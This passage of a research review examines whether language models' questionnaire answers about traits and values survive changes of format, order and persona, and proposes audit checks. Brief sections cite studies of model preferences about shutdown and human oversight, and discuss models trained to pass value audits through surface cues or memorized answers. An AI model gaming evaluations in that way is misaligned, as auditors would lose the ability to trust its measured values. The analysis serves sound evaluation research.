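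Newer models stay in character much better, at least when they describe themselves. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, told seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each model wrote about a day at work and completed a 12-item questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. Three judge models rated the writing with the observer version of the questionnaire. On a sample of 20 texts, the judges' average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

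| Character | Average self-report | Average observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Low ADHD | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate ADHD | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| High ADHD | 29.0 | 20.0 |

The assigned character accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports, and the choice between three equivalent prompts for 0.5%. The second figure understates the effect of the prompt because the statistical model estimated one constant effect for each prompt, so effects in opposite directions partly canceled out. For the moderate character, the average self-report was 21.1 when the prompt described the character in words and 15.1 when it used numerical ratings. For the high character, the numerical version gave the higher score, 30.1 against 28.2. The character's share was large partly because the characters were so different from one another.

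When the models answered as the default assistant, without a character, they reported nearly as many symptoms as the moderate character, but observers saw almost none in their writing. Their answers averaged about 1.2 per item on a scale with a maximum of 3, so they may have been choosing middling answers instead of describing themselves.

In conversations of 18 turns, the high character's self-report stayed at about 28, while its observer rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The decline was largest for GPT-5.1 (5.5 points) and smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.6 points). The character may have faded, the later turns may have given it fewer occasions to show symptoms, or the judges may have rated longer texts differently. The self-report is an easier test because the model can reread its character's description in the prompt each time it answers. As with Serapio-García and colleagues' simulated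 respondents, a stable score from a model playing a character is not evidence that the default assistant has the trait.

Most of these studies varied the content, the character or the setting more than the format of the test, so they are better evidence about stability across settings than across formats.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kriegmair and Wulff | Prompt for each scale | Words and models | Word-specific differences between models, 16.9% of variance |
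| Plisiecki and colleagues | Items and answer scales | Models, questionnaires, answering as a human | One shared pattern, 47.1% of variance between models |
| Han and colleagues | Questionnaires and tasks | System prompt, temperature, assigned persona | Effect of the persona on self-reports, but little effect on behavior |
| Contreras | Questionnaire items | Models, self-report or observed behavior | Reliable self-reports, with a moderate link to behavior only for verbosity |
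| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Writing task and competition | Promised outcome | Rankings in forced choices, but no effect on quality |
| *LLMs Contain Multitudes* | Pairs of options | Task, wording, temperature | Broad order of outcomes, but not exchange rates |
| Kovač and colleagues | Questionnaire items | Conversation topic and length, character | One model's order of values in the best cases, but not the order of characters |
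| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | Questionnaire items | Character, prompt design, conversation length | Self-reports in character, while visible signs declined |

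## Does a failure of invariance show that there is no trait?

When a model's answers change with the order of the options, a researcher could conclude that these answers don't support a claim about the model's values, or that the model has no such values. Gupta and colleagues' advice against self-assessment tests needs only the weaker conclusion. Meyer and colleagues, whose results are among the most damaging to published profiles, warn against jumping to the stronger one. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

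1. A trait or value is a disposition to respond to the content of a question or situation.
2. A respondent with such a disposition gives the same answer when only irrelevant features change.
3. Language models' answers often change when only irrelevant features change.
4. So these answers do not express a trait or value.
5. So nobody should attribute the trait or value to the model.

The argument's opening definition of a trait is hard to dispute. A firm habit of answering "B" is also a disposition, but it isn't the one a fairness test is supposed to measure. Some models' answers change much more than others'. On the fairness dilemma, Claude Fable 5 mostly chose the fair option under either label, while Claude Opus 4.8 always gave the same letter. The argument therefore has to be made about a particular model and a particular test.

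A model can have a trait and still give different answers when the format changes, because a disposition shows itself only when nothing interferes. A glass packed in foam doesn't break when someone drops the box, but it is still fragile. Answers that change with the format can also still express a trait, because an answer can depend on both content and format. Meyer and colleagues use an equation in which trait and response bias are separate terms that add up to one answer.

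The final step follows only if there is no other evidence for the trait. Even then, it is a reason not to attribute the trait to the model, which is different from denying that the model has it.

### Two respondents who fail the same test

Suppose a student and a voter each complete a short opinion survey twice. The boxes run from "disagree" to "agree" on the standard form and from "agree" to "disagree" on the reversed form. The student ticks the first box every time without reading. The voter has firm views but doesn't notice the scale has changed, and ticks the same boxes as before. The table shows the opinions the survey records.

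| Statement | Student, standard | Student, reversed | Voter, standard | Voter, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School meals should be free | disagree | agree | agree | disagree |
| The voting age should be lower | disagree | agree | disagree | agree |
| The city needs more cycle lanes | disagree | agree | agree | disagree |
| Inheritance tax should end | disagree | agree | disagree | agree |

Both respondents reverse their recorded answer to all four statements, so a count of reversals can't tell them apart. But the voter's answers are more informative, because both times the voter puts school meals and cycle lanes on one side and the other two proposals on the other. A researcher could tell from this that the voter responds to content, and could find out which side is which by adding a statement with an obvious answer, such as "Paris is in France".

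The student's answers contain no information about the proposals. This does not show that the student has no opinions about them, and a conversation might reveal strong ones.

Language models can resemble either respondent. The five models that gave the same number for all 300 personality items behaved like the student. A model that used Kriegmair and Wulff's excitement scale backwards would be like the voter, because its ratings would still separate exciting words from calm ones.

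### A value hidden by a stronger habit

A response habit can mask a value, much as packing foam can keep a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. In the earlier two-option example, where content has a weak pull (v = 0.4) and the first position a strong one (p = 4), the model picks the first option 98.8% of the time when it favors that option's content and 97.3% of the time when it favors the other's. A researcher would need roughly 1,400 answers in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, far more than the 20 that Won and colleagues collected.

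But the fact that a habit could mask a value is not evidence that it does. Someone who claims that a habit is masking a value should be able to weaken the habit and show the value that appears. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's position lock mostly disappeared with reasoning enabled, which is consistent with masking, but the reasoning may instead have produced a preference that did not exist before.

Weakening the habit in several unrelated ways, such as giving the model room to reason, replacing the letters with words, or asking for an open answer, would help to separate these explanations. If the model makes the same choices each time, it probably had the preference all along, but if its choices change with the method, the methods are probably creating them. If a value stays masked in every setting where people use the model, knowing about it does little to help an auditor predict what the model will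 do there.

### A test that does not suit the respondent

Invariance can also fail because the test is bad. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) liken giving a language model a human personality test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. A reading of zero would not show that the robot is dead.

Psychologists check whether a test works equally well in two groups by looking for a property called measurement invariance. Despite the similar name, it concerns groups of respondents instead of prompt formats. A test has this property if respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to:

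F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

A personality test is invariant between people and language models if, at the same trait level, both groups have the same distribution of answers. If invariance fails, Sühr and colleagues conclude that either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if models have a personality at all. They add that nobody can prove that models lack personality.

In one study, GPT-4 answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times. For an item about being inventive, openness explained an estimated share of about 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's.

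This comparison is weak evidence against a trait in GPT-4, because a perfectly stable trait would explain none of the variation between 100 runs of one model. Han and colleagues' comparison of runs has the same weakness. Sühr and colleagues also left out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answer never varied, which could result from either a firm trait or a fixed choice of letter. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. They report that the test also failed when earlier work created variation by other means, such as assigning personas.

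A researcher who blames the test needs a different one to support the claim that a model has the trait. If a questionnaire doesn't suit models, a high agreeableness score from it is no better evidence than an unstable one. Sühr and colleagues favor a definition by Borsboom and colleagues, on which a test is valid if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. Showing this can take a long time. Psychologists began to propose in 1974 that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory, and it took decades of experiments to establish that the two are distinct.

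Those experiments could have contradicted the theory, and a claim that a model has a trait must also be open to contradiction by experiment. If a model fails test after test and defenders of the claim blame the test each time, the supposed trait no longer explains anything researchers can observe. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the tests or the models are at fault. They note that models' behavior depends strongly on context by design, so it is unclear whether anything stable underlies it apart from tendencies from post-training, such as helpfulness and sycophancy.

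### Weak preferences and variable behavior

Some reversals are compatible with having preferences. A person who likes tea and coffee about equally may take whichever the waiter mentions first and still prefer some drinks to others. If models reversed their choices only between options they valued almost equally, their stronger preferences could still be genuine.

But as with GPT-4o's choice between a car and money, a reversal alone doesn't show that the options were nearly equal. With p = 4, swapping the order would reverse a model's choice even if it would choose one option 95% of the time without a position effect (v = 2.9). So the defense needs separate evidence that the preferences were weak, such as reversals becoming rare once the researcher makes one option much better.

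The evidence is mixed. Laya, the decision model in Khan and Logesh's study, changed its answer far more often when its confidence was low, as the defense predicts. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested a similar prediction on survey questions. For seven of their nine models, they report no link between a model's uncertainty about a question and how much its answers changed when the question did. The correlations ranged from −0.85 to 0.59 across models and types of change.

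When the defense succeeds, it also weakens the published claim. Suppose GPT-4o reverses a choice between lives in two countries because it values them almost equally. Its values may be coherent, but a report that it strongly prefers one country's people would be wrong.

A related defense is that a trait is a distribution of behavior rather than a fixed answer. A talkative person, for example, is sometimes silent. Meyer and colleagues point to newer methods for inferring a model's disposition from its behavior across large sets of stimuli, so that a single changed answer doesn't refute the claim that the model has the trait.

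This is a reasonable way to think about traits, but it still requires invariance. The distribution of answers should stay the same across formats, even if individual answers don't. Suppose two models each choose the fair option in 70% of their answers. The first does so 70% of the time in either order. The second does so 100% of the time when the fair option comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The first model's answers vary, but their distribution doesn't depend on the order. The second model averages 70% only because the researcher used both orders equally often. That average would badly mislead a developer whose product always lists the fair option second.

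### What an attribution has to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's work offers a way to compare rival descriptions of the same answers without first settling what a value consists of. When we take what he calls the intentional stance toward a system, we treat it as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. Views that say a system has beliefs and desires if it can be successfully interpreted in this way are often called interpretationist.

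Dennett (1991) proposes in *Real Patterns* that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. The description may have exceptions. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots that form black and white bars with a few dots out of place. Describing the bars and listing the misplaced dots takes much less information than giving the color of all 900.

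The same test can compare the claim that a model values fairness with the claim that it answers B. In this invented example, two models each face six dilemmas twice, once with the fair option labeled A and once with it labeled B.

| Dilemma | Model P, fair option is A | Model P, fair option is B | Model Q, fair option is A | Model Q, fair option is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B |
| 2 | A | B | B | B |
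| 3 | A | B | B | B |
| 4 | A | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |
| 6 | B | B | B | B |

The description "It values fairness" matches 10 of Model P's 12 answers and 7 of Model Q's. "It answers B" matches 8 of Model P's and 11 of Model Q's. If the researcher had labeled the fair option B every time, both descriptions would have matched every answer from both models, and the researcher could not have used the data to choose between them.

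Listing 12 answers in full takes 12 bits. The alternative is to state a rule, the number of exceptions k, and which answers they are:

length in bits = log₂(13) + log₂(number of ways to choose k answers from 12)

The first term is needed because k can be any of 13 numbers, from 0 to 12. For Model P, the fairness rule has two exceptions and takes 9.7 bits, while the letter rule has four and takes 12.7, which is more than the full list takes. For Model Q, the letter rule takes 7.3 bits and the fairness rule 13.3. By this measure, Model P's answers support a description in terms of fairness and Model Q's don't. The calculation leaves out the bits needed to state the rule itself, and a real study would need far more than 12 answers.

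With 120 answers in the same proportions, both rules would take fewer bits than the full list for Model P, at about 82 bits for fairness and 113 for the letter. Dennett allows for more than one real pattern in the same data. He imagines Jones and Brown, who can both make money betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a certain rate of errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and makes fewer errors, but has to work harder.

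Someone like Jones, betting on Model P's answers, would say that it values fairness and expect to be wrong one time in six. Someone like Brown would notice that the errors occur only when the fair option is A, and would say that the model values fairness but also leans toward B. Brown's description is longer, but it still attributes the value to the model. Attributing a value to a model can therefore predict its answers well even when invariance partly fails.

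An attribution should also predict more than the answers that suggested it. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, worries that Dennett makes attribution too easy, since anyone could say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 65 degrees. He proposes a "unity condition", on which talk of wants is legitimate only if it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. His example is an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One rule linking the chemical to the movement covers all of this behavior, so there is no need to say that the animal wants food. But if an animal gets food in many different ways and in response to many signals, only the idea of getting food unites what it does.

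Model Q is like the animal with the tentacles. Model P would satisfy Bennett's condition much better if it also defended equal shares in an essay and advised a user to split a bill evenly. We can't predict from "it answers B" what a model would write in an essay. Bennett applies the same condition to deciding which want to attribute. If the fair option was always also the kinder one, a researcher can't tell from the answers whether the model values fairness or kindness, and needs dilemmas where the two conflict.

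Dennett makes a similar point about a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". How passers-by interpret the sign predicts the size of the crowd better than its color or typeface does, so it is right to explain the crowd by their beliefs. For Model Q, an option's label predicts the answer better than its meaning does.

Other philosophers ask for more than prediction. Dennett describes Jerry Fodor as holding that beliefs must correspond to structures in the brain. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both language models' internal representations and their dispositions to act. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss the idea that models only transmit human content, as a photocopier does, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* Frankish (2024) asks whether models converse for reasons, as people do, in *What are large language models doing*. On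 stricter views like these, a model could pass every format test and still have no values, and a model that failed the predictive test would be even less likely to have them.

### Different formats, different characters

According to the simulator view, a model can produce many characters, and the prompt helps determine which one replies. This suggests a role-play reading of unstable answers, in which a different character may be answering when the format changes, and each character has stable values of its own. If so, the conflicting answers do not show that any one character is inconsistent.

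Some prompts could plausibly call up a character. One version of Aithos's insider-trading test named the trading agent Gekko, which could easily do so. Swapping two labels could much less plausibly have that effect. To explain Claude Opus 4.8's 40 answers of "B" this way, we would have to suppose that the fair option calls up a character who opposes fairness when it is labeled A and one who supports fairness when it is labeled B.

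Critics can also object that the role-play reading makes attributions unfalsifiable. If every changed answer means a new character, no answer could count against a claim about any character's values. Dennett points out that one can refute an interpretation by forcing its defenders into increasingly far-fetched explanations, and positing a new character for each arrangement of labels would be a good example of such an explanation.

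Defenders of this reading can avoid this objection if, before seeing the disputed answers, they predict which features of a prompt call up which character. The model's other answers in the same format must then fit that character. Suppose they claim that a bare exam layout calls up a cautious character. The model should then also make cautious choices on other subjects in that layout, whichever letter marks the cautious option.

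The mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted is not evidence that a prompt's format determines which character a model takes on, because the inconsistencies remained even when the prompt version and order were fixed. They also claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

Even if the role-play reading is right about a case, the published claim that "the model" has the value would be too broad and has to change, because the value would belong to one character under one kind of prompt. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should not decide ad hoc whether a model counts as an individual or a population. Researchers make that decision ad hoc when they treat a model as one individual if its answers agree and as a cast of characters if they don't.

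### Order effects in people

Human answers also depend on wording and order, so if this dependence showed that a model has no values, it would show that people have none either. In written surveys, people tend to prefer options near the top of the list. They also tend to agree with statements, and they may answer differently when asked whether something should be "forbidden" instead of "not allowed". Survey researchers still treat the answers as evidence of opinion. The shifts are usually regular, and smaller when people are confident in their opinions.

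The answer therefore depends on how large the effects are and what pattern they follow. On personality scales, response bias explains most of the differences between models but only a small part of the differences between people. Tjuatja and colleagues studied the pattern of such effects in nine versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and changed them in five ways that shift people's answers, such as reversing the options or removing the middle one. They also made three kinds of spelling changes that, according to earlier research, do not affect people. This gave 2,578 pairs of questions, and each model answered each version 50 times.

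No model shifted in the human direction on all five of the changes that affect people's answers, and every model's answers changed significantly with at least some of the misspellings. When the researchers scrambled the inner letters of words in one set of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the first answer about 29 percentage points less often. Chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the base versions to the changes that affect people, especially changes of wording, but more to misspellings. Where misspellings significantly affected both versions, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat version.

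The study's results on answer order are harder to interpret. Tjuatja and colleagues report a human-like shift in the three base models, the opposite shift in four others and no clear effect in two. But the formula they give subtracts the count for one answer from the count for a different answer. With this formula, a model that always picked the first option would score zero, and one that always chose the same content could score high without any order effect.

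The study compares the direction of the effects in models and people, but not their size, and its models date from 2023. It is good evidence that those models were not sensitive in the way people are, which matters to researchers who use models in place of human respondents. It can't show whether current models are more or less sensitive than people.

Pollsters' way of handling order effects would also suit claims about models. If reversing the options moves a result by five points, a pollster can still report a 70–30 majority, but not a 52–48 one. Similarly, a format effect undermines a claim about a model's values if the effect is large enough to produce or reverse the claimed difference.

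## Checks that a claim about a model's traits or values should pass

Each study of a language model has to measure how much the order of the answers changes its results. Pollsters know from long experience roughly how large this effect can be, but in language models it varies too much between models and tests for researchers to rely on a general estimate. A study that makes broader or stronger claims also needs more checks.

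To report that a model tends to give some answer on one test, a researcher needs repeated samples and a full account of the prompt and settings. To claim that the answer's content stays the same across formats, the researcher must also vary the layout, labels, order and type of question. To predict how the model will act, the researcher needs evidence of how it has acted. The table lists the checks roughly in this order.

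| Check | How to run it | What it excludes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish the model version, date, access route, system prompt and settings | Hidden differences between studies | The effects of the settings themselves |
| Many formats | Ask every item in a sample of layouts and instructions | A result that one layout produced | A bias common to all the sampled formats |
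| Separate swaps | Move contents and labels independently | Position bias and label bias | The pull of an option's length or tone |
| Per-item reversals | Report each item in each order beside the pooled average | A fixed letter that looks like neutrality | Weak leanings, if samples are few |
| Balanced reverse keying | Make agreement count against the trait on half of the items | A habit of agreeing or disagreeing | Flattering self-description |
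| Neutral answer | Ask each question with and without one | A ranking that appears only under pressure to choose | A trained refusal to take sides |
| Open answers | Let the model write freely, and have people check the coding | A choice that depends on the listed options | Habits of style that look like opinions |
| Reasoning on and off | Repeat the test in both modes | A result that holds in only one mode | Whether reasoning revealed a preference or created it |
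| Held-out behavior | Predict conduct on tasks that played no part in the test | A self-description without consequences | Conduct in situations unlike those tasks |
| Preregistration | Publish the formats, scoring and predictions before collecting data | Choosing a format after seeing its result | A flaw in the registered test |

### Why swapping the order is not enough

Researchers usually guard against order effects in forced-choice questions by averaging the results over both orders. Won and colleagues showed that this average can't distinguish an indifferent model from one that always picks the same letter. It also doesn't show whether a model favors a letter or a position. That difference matters to a developer whose product lists options without letters, because only a position bias would persist there.

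On a rating scale, a model that always picks "agree", wherever it appears, will pass a check that swaps the order of the answers. Only reverse-keyed items, such as those Meyer and colleagues used, reveal this tendency. The neutral answer also has a position and a label, so it has to be moved with the others.

Swapping also leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) used five equivalent versions each of the task instruction, the item, the option symbols and the persona description, which combine into 5⁴ = 625 prompts for one item and one persona. They reworded the persona descriptions themselves and took the other versions from published research. They ran these prompts for five personas on 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and read the probability of each answer on a five-point scale.

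The distance between two sets of answers can be measured as the average number of steps that probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one set into the other. If a model puts all the probability on 3 under one prompt and divides it equally between 3 and 4 under another, the distance is 0.5. On a Big Five inventory, the average distance between equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model. Changing the instructions or option symbols usually moved the answers more than rewording the item did.

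To compare these shifts with the effect of the persona, which should affect the answers, they calculated an artifact share:

artifact share = variation from the four irrelevant components / (that variation + variation from the persona)

If the irrelevant components explain 30% of the variation in answers and the persona explains 20%, the irrelevant components' share of the explained variation is 0.30/0.50 = 60%. Some items had shares above 50% even in the 14-billion-parameter models. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the persona descriptions may contain little information about Big Five traits, which would inflate the share. They also never reversed the order of the options, so the swaps are still needed alongside their design.

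### Open answers, reasoning and access

Agreement between multiple-choice and open answers would be good evidence that the list of options did not create a preference, but the two may not agree. *GYROval* cites a study called STONIC in which the median correlation between a model's values on a questionnaire and in its free-text replies was only 0.04. Either measure could be at fault, so the coding of the replies needs validation.

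Researchers often have a second model score the replies, and may have it do so twice to show that the scores are reliable. In a pilot with 20 replies, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) obtained identical scores both times, for a reliability of 1.000. A judge that scored every reply by its length would get the same reliability. The paper recommends scoring the same replies with several phrasings of the instructions instead. This shows how much the scores depend on the phrasing, but people still have to score a sample of the replies themselves to check whether the model's scores are right.

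Turning reasoning on may change few of a model's choices. In five models tested by GYROval's developers, 90% to 97% of choices stayed the same, but Won and colleagues found large changes in models that had kept choosing the same answer letter. This comparison isn't possible with every model. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro returned an error whenever he disabled reasoning.

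Researchers who use a company's service can disclose only the part of the prompt they can see. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) left closed models out of its main tests partly because providers reportedly alter prompts without saying so. Reporting the model version, date and access route at least lets others look for a change.

A paper should also disclose settings that seem minor, such as a limit on reply length. In Hung's study, such a limit cut off 32.4% of the replies from Hermes 3, an open model. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions that asked for a score. Questions that asked for an exchange rate between outcomes produced usable answers 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for a test that described an outcome's intensity in words. Hung had to exclude three of his eight models from the main analysis, including Claude, because too many of their scores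 were missing. Without these counts, readers can't tell which models a published average describes.

### Behavior and preregistration

To test whether a score predicts behavior, the researcher first writes down the prediction, for example that one model will divide money more equally than another. The tasks should come from outside the original test and vary in format, since irrelevant details can also affect behavior. The researcher should then compare the prediction with a simpler one, such as that the model chooses the second option. If the simpler one predicts the divisions equally well, the test has not supported a claim about fairness.

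Measuring a model's internal activity doesn't avoid the format problem. A probe is a small program that reads a property such as a value from that activity. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the variance in its probe's readings was attributable to the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability could rise to only 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.541 with unlimited prompt wrappers.

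Preregistration matters because researchers who can try many formats are more likely to find a difference by chance. If two models do not differ, and a researcher compares them in ten independent formats at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Hung recorded his analysis rules and predictions in the project's repository before the main run, and notes that this is weaker than registering them publicly with a third party. He had predicted that all his tests would agree in direction, but two of the ten correlations between them were negative. One of his rules required him to distinguish a scoring error from a real disagreement. He favored real disagreement but could not rule out a scoring error. Without the recorded prediction, a researcher might have reversed the scoring of the scale that disagreed and reported agreement.

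### Separating the model from the format

A variance-components analysis shows how much of the difference between scores comes from the models and how much from the formats. The researcher gives every model the same test in every format, with several samples of each combination, and divides the variance of the scores into four parts:

- **Model:** lasting differences between the models' averages.
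- **Format:** shifts that affect all models equally.
- **Model-by-format:** shifts that affect some models more than others.
- **Residual:** variation between samples of the same model in the same format.

The estimates come from mean squares, which measure how far averages are spread out, scaled by the number of answers behind each average. With F formats and R samples per format:

residual = MS(residual)

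model-by-format = (MS(model-by-format) − MS(residual)) / R

model = (MS(model) − MS(model-by-format)) / (F × R)

Suppose a study with five formats and ten samples per format finds mean squares of 0.25 for the residual, 1.75 for model-by-format and 6.75 for model. The residual variance is 0.25, the model-by-format variance is (1.75 − 0.25)/10 = 0.15, and the model variance is (6.75 − 1.75)/50 = 0.10.

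Each combination needs at least two samples, because with only one, the highest-order interaction can't be separated from the residual. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains this for a similar design.

The reliability of a comparison between models is the model variance divided by itself plus the remaining error. With these invented variances:

reliability = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.15/F + 0.25/(F × R))

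| Formats | Samples per format | Calls per item | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.85 |

Extra samples reduce only the last term. With one format, reliability cannot exceed 0.10/0.25 = 0.40, however many times the researcher repeats the question. Ten calls spread over ten formats give much higher reliability than a hundred calls in one format.

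This formula suits a claim that one model scores higher than another. It leaves out format variance because a change of format shifts all models' scores together. For a claim about one model's level, such as a score of 4.2 on agreeableness, that variance also counts as error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports separate coefficients for these two kinds of claim. If the format variance in the example were 0.05, the reliability of the level with one format and ten samples would be 0.10/0.325 = 0.31 instead of 0.36.

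Hung applied the method to real preferences. He used five tests to ask models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, memory loss and human oversight. One test was a forced choice, and another asked the model to predict its own choice. Two measured how intense an outcome had to become before the model gave up points to avoid it, and the last asked for exchange rates. For the five models with complete data, he estimated how reliably the tests captured what was distinctive about each model's ranking of the outcomes.

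With five tests and five samples, the reliability was 0.348. Doubling the samples would raise it to 0.378, and doubling the tests would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 tests. For single outcomes, differences between models on human oversight had a reliability of 0.894, but the analysis found no stable difference on weight deletion.

These figures weaken claims about format less than they first appear to. The five tests use different questions, so a model could reasonably rank the outcomes differently across them. Forced choice and self-prediction agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), so they hardly count as two tests. The study was also done in a short research sprint.

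Estimates from only a few models are imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured the reliability of five models' safety scores across benchmarks and scaffolds, the software that manages a model's steps and tools. It estimated a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which covers most of the possible range.

Even a high, precise reliability does not establish a trait, because the analysis also counts a stable response bias as a difference between models.

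### What a full audit costs

An audit with 50 items, two answer orders, two label sets, five formats and ten samples of each combination needs 50 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 10 = 10,000 calls per model. Testing with reasoning on and off doubles this. That is manageable for short answers, since Hung made 11,528 calls in 102 minutes, but the cost grows with more models or longer replies.

The simplest way to get more reliability from the same number of calls is to use more formats and fewer samples per format. With the invented variances, five formats with ten samples each give a reliability of 0.74, while 25 formats with two samples each give 0.90, both for 10,000 calls. Swapping the answer order can also be a better use of calls than repetition. In one comparison cited by GYROval, GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of answers agreed with the reference judgments slightly more often with swapped orders (62.5%) than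 with more repeats at the same cost (60.9%).

A study can also cover more formats by asking fewer questions in each. Mizrahi and colleagues collected roughly 5,000 paraphrased instructions for 25 tasks and tested each on 100 random questions instead of the full set. On 15 of the tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. In one case, the model T0pp came first with one instruction and ninth with another. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and many of the tasks were scored by strict answer matching, which probably exaggerates the differences.

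The best way to summarize a model's results across prompt formats depends on how the summary will be used. A developer who will tune the prompt may care about the model's best result, while someone who wants robustness needs the average. When measuring values, no prompt's result counts as the best, so it makes sense to report the average and the range across formats.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, went further with PromptEval, which estimates results for combinations that nobody has tested. It works as follows:

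1. Take a template that has had the fewest tests so far, and pair it with one of the least-used questions.
2. Repeat until the budget runs out.
3. Fit a score θᵢ for each template and a difficulty βⱼ for each question, with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)) that the answer is correct.
4. Use the fitted model to fill in the untested combinations, then compute each template's average.

PromptEval estimates the whole distribution of scores across prompt templates, including the median and the extremes. On MMLU, it did this for 100 templates with as many model calls as two ordinary tests. The reduction in calls would be smaller on a 50-item questionnaire, where two ordinary tests amount to 100 calls, or one per template.

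PromptEval is also harder to apply to value tests. A researcher could replace "correct" with "chose the fair option", but in the basic model a template makes that choice either more likely on every question or less likely on every question. A template that draws the model toward "B" would raise the count where B is fair and lower it where A is fair. These effects would largely cancel out in θᵢ, so PromptEval would show little difference from the template. PromptEval can reduce the number of formats a study needs to test only once the study has balanced positions and labels.

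### GYROval, a benchmark built to test stability

GYROval measures cultural values with 224 short scenarios, each offering two legitimate courses of action. Half set obedience against personal freedom (the "emancipative" side), and the other half set sacred against secular values. The scenarios cover every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight narrower values. The roles are advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf and judging another person's conduct. Twenty models were tested in English, and eleven of them were also tested in Russian and at a second temperature.

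The benchmark uses Kendall's W to measure how consistently the models keep the same rank order when these features change. W is 1 if the ranking is identical in every condition, and it averages 1/m for m random rankings.

| Feature varied | Conditions | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.25 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.14 |
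| Language | 2 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.50 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.50 |

All the figures are clearly above chance, but the models' ranking is stable only at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, while T-Lite, a Russian model, moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative scale. The scores were less stable than the ranks. The average share of emancipative or secular choices was 0.573 when models acted as agents and 0.797 when they judged someone else's conduct. GYROval therefore supports some comparisons between models, but not claims about how emancipative a model is in general.

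The main weakness is that each scenario always listed its options in the same order. Among the 141 scenarios whose options an automatic check could classify, the emancipative or secular answer came second in 129, or 91.5%. If the other scenarios are similar, a model that always chose the second option would score about 0.92 in every role, theme and language. It would score higher than all twenty models, whose scores ran from 0.551 to 0.839, and its rank would never change.

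Position bias alone can't explain the observed scores, because they changed considerably with role and theme. But if the bias were stronger in some models than in others, it would distort the ranking, and stability across conditions would not reveal this. The second option was also longer on average and more hedged. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but its records omit the models, the number of items and the size of the effect. A rerun with the options in both orders is planned.

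The same problem affects GYROval's internal evidence. Adding a "value direction" to the internal activity of four open models reversed between 50% and 100% of their choices, but that direction may represent "second option" as much as it represents any value.

GYROval's repeated runs were a poor use of model calls. At temperature zero, the typical model gave the same answer in about 99.5% of the 30 or more runs per scenario, so thousands of answers contained little more information than one per scenario. Thirty calls could have covered 15 prompt templates in both orders, but GYROval used only one template. Most of its evidence concerns stability across situations rather than formats, because changing the role or theme changes the content of a question. It also has no human baseline or test of behavior, and its developers have yet to add a planned variance-components analysis.

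### Training a model to pass

Once these checks become standard, developers could train models to pass them. Khan and Logesh have shown that training can nearly eliminate order effects in a small decision model. A critic could object that such training makes a model's answers consistent without giving it a value.

A model can pass the checks on format without holding the value it appears to hold. For example, a model that has learned always to choose the longer option will give the same answer however the options are lettered, ordered or separated. If the fair option is longer in most dilemmas, the model will appear to value fairness. A model trained to memorize one answer to each published dilemma could also pass.

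Auditors can make it harder for a model to pass by relying on surface cues or memorized answers. They can keep some formats and dilemmas secret, and rewrite options so that the value and the surface cue favor different ones. A model that chose the fair option because it was longer will switch when that option becomes the shorter one. Memorized answers won't help a model with a new dilemma, or when it has to divide a budget instead of picking a letter.

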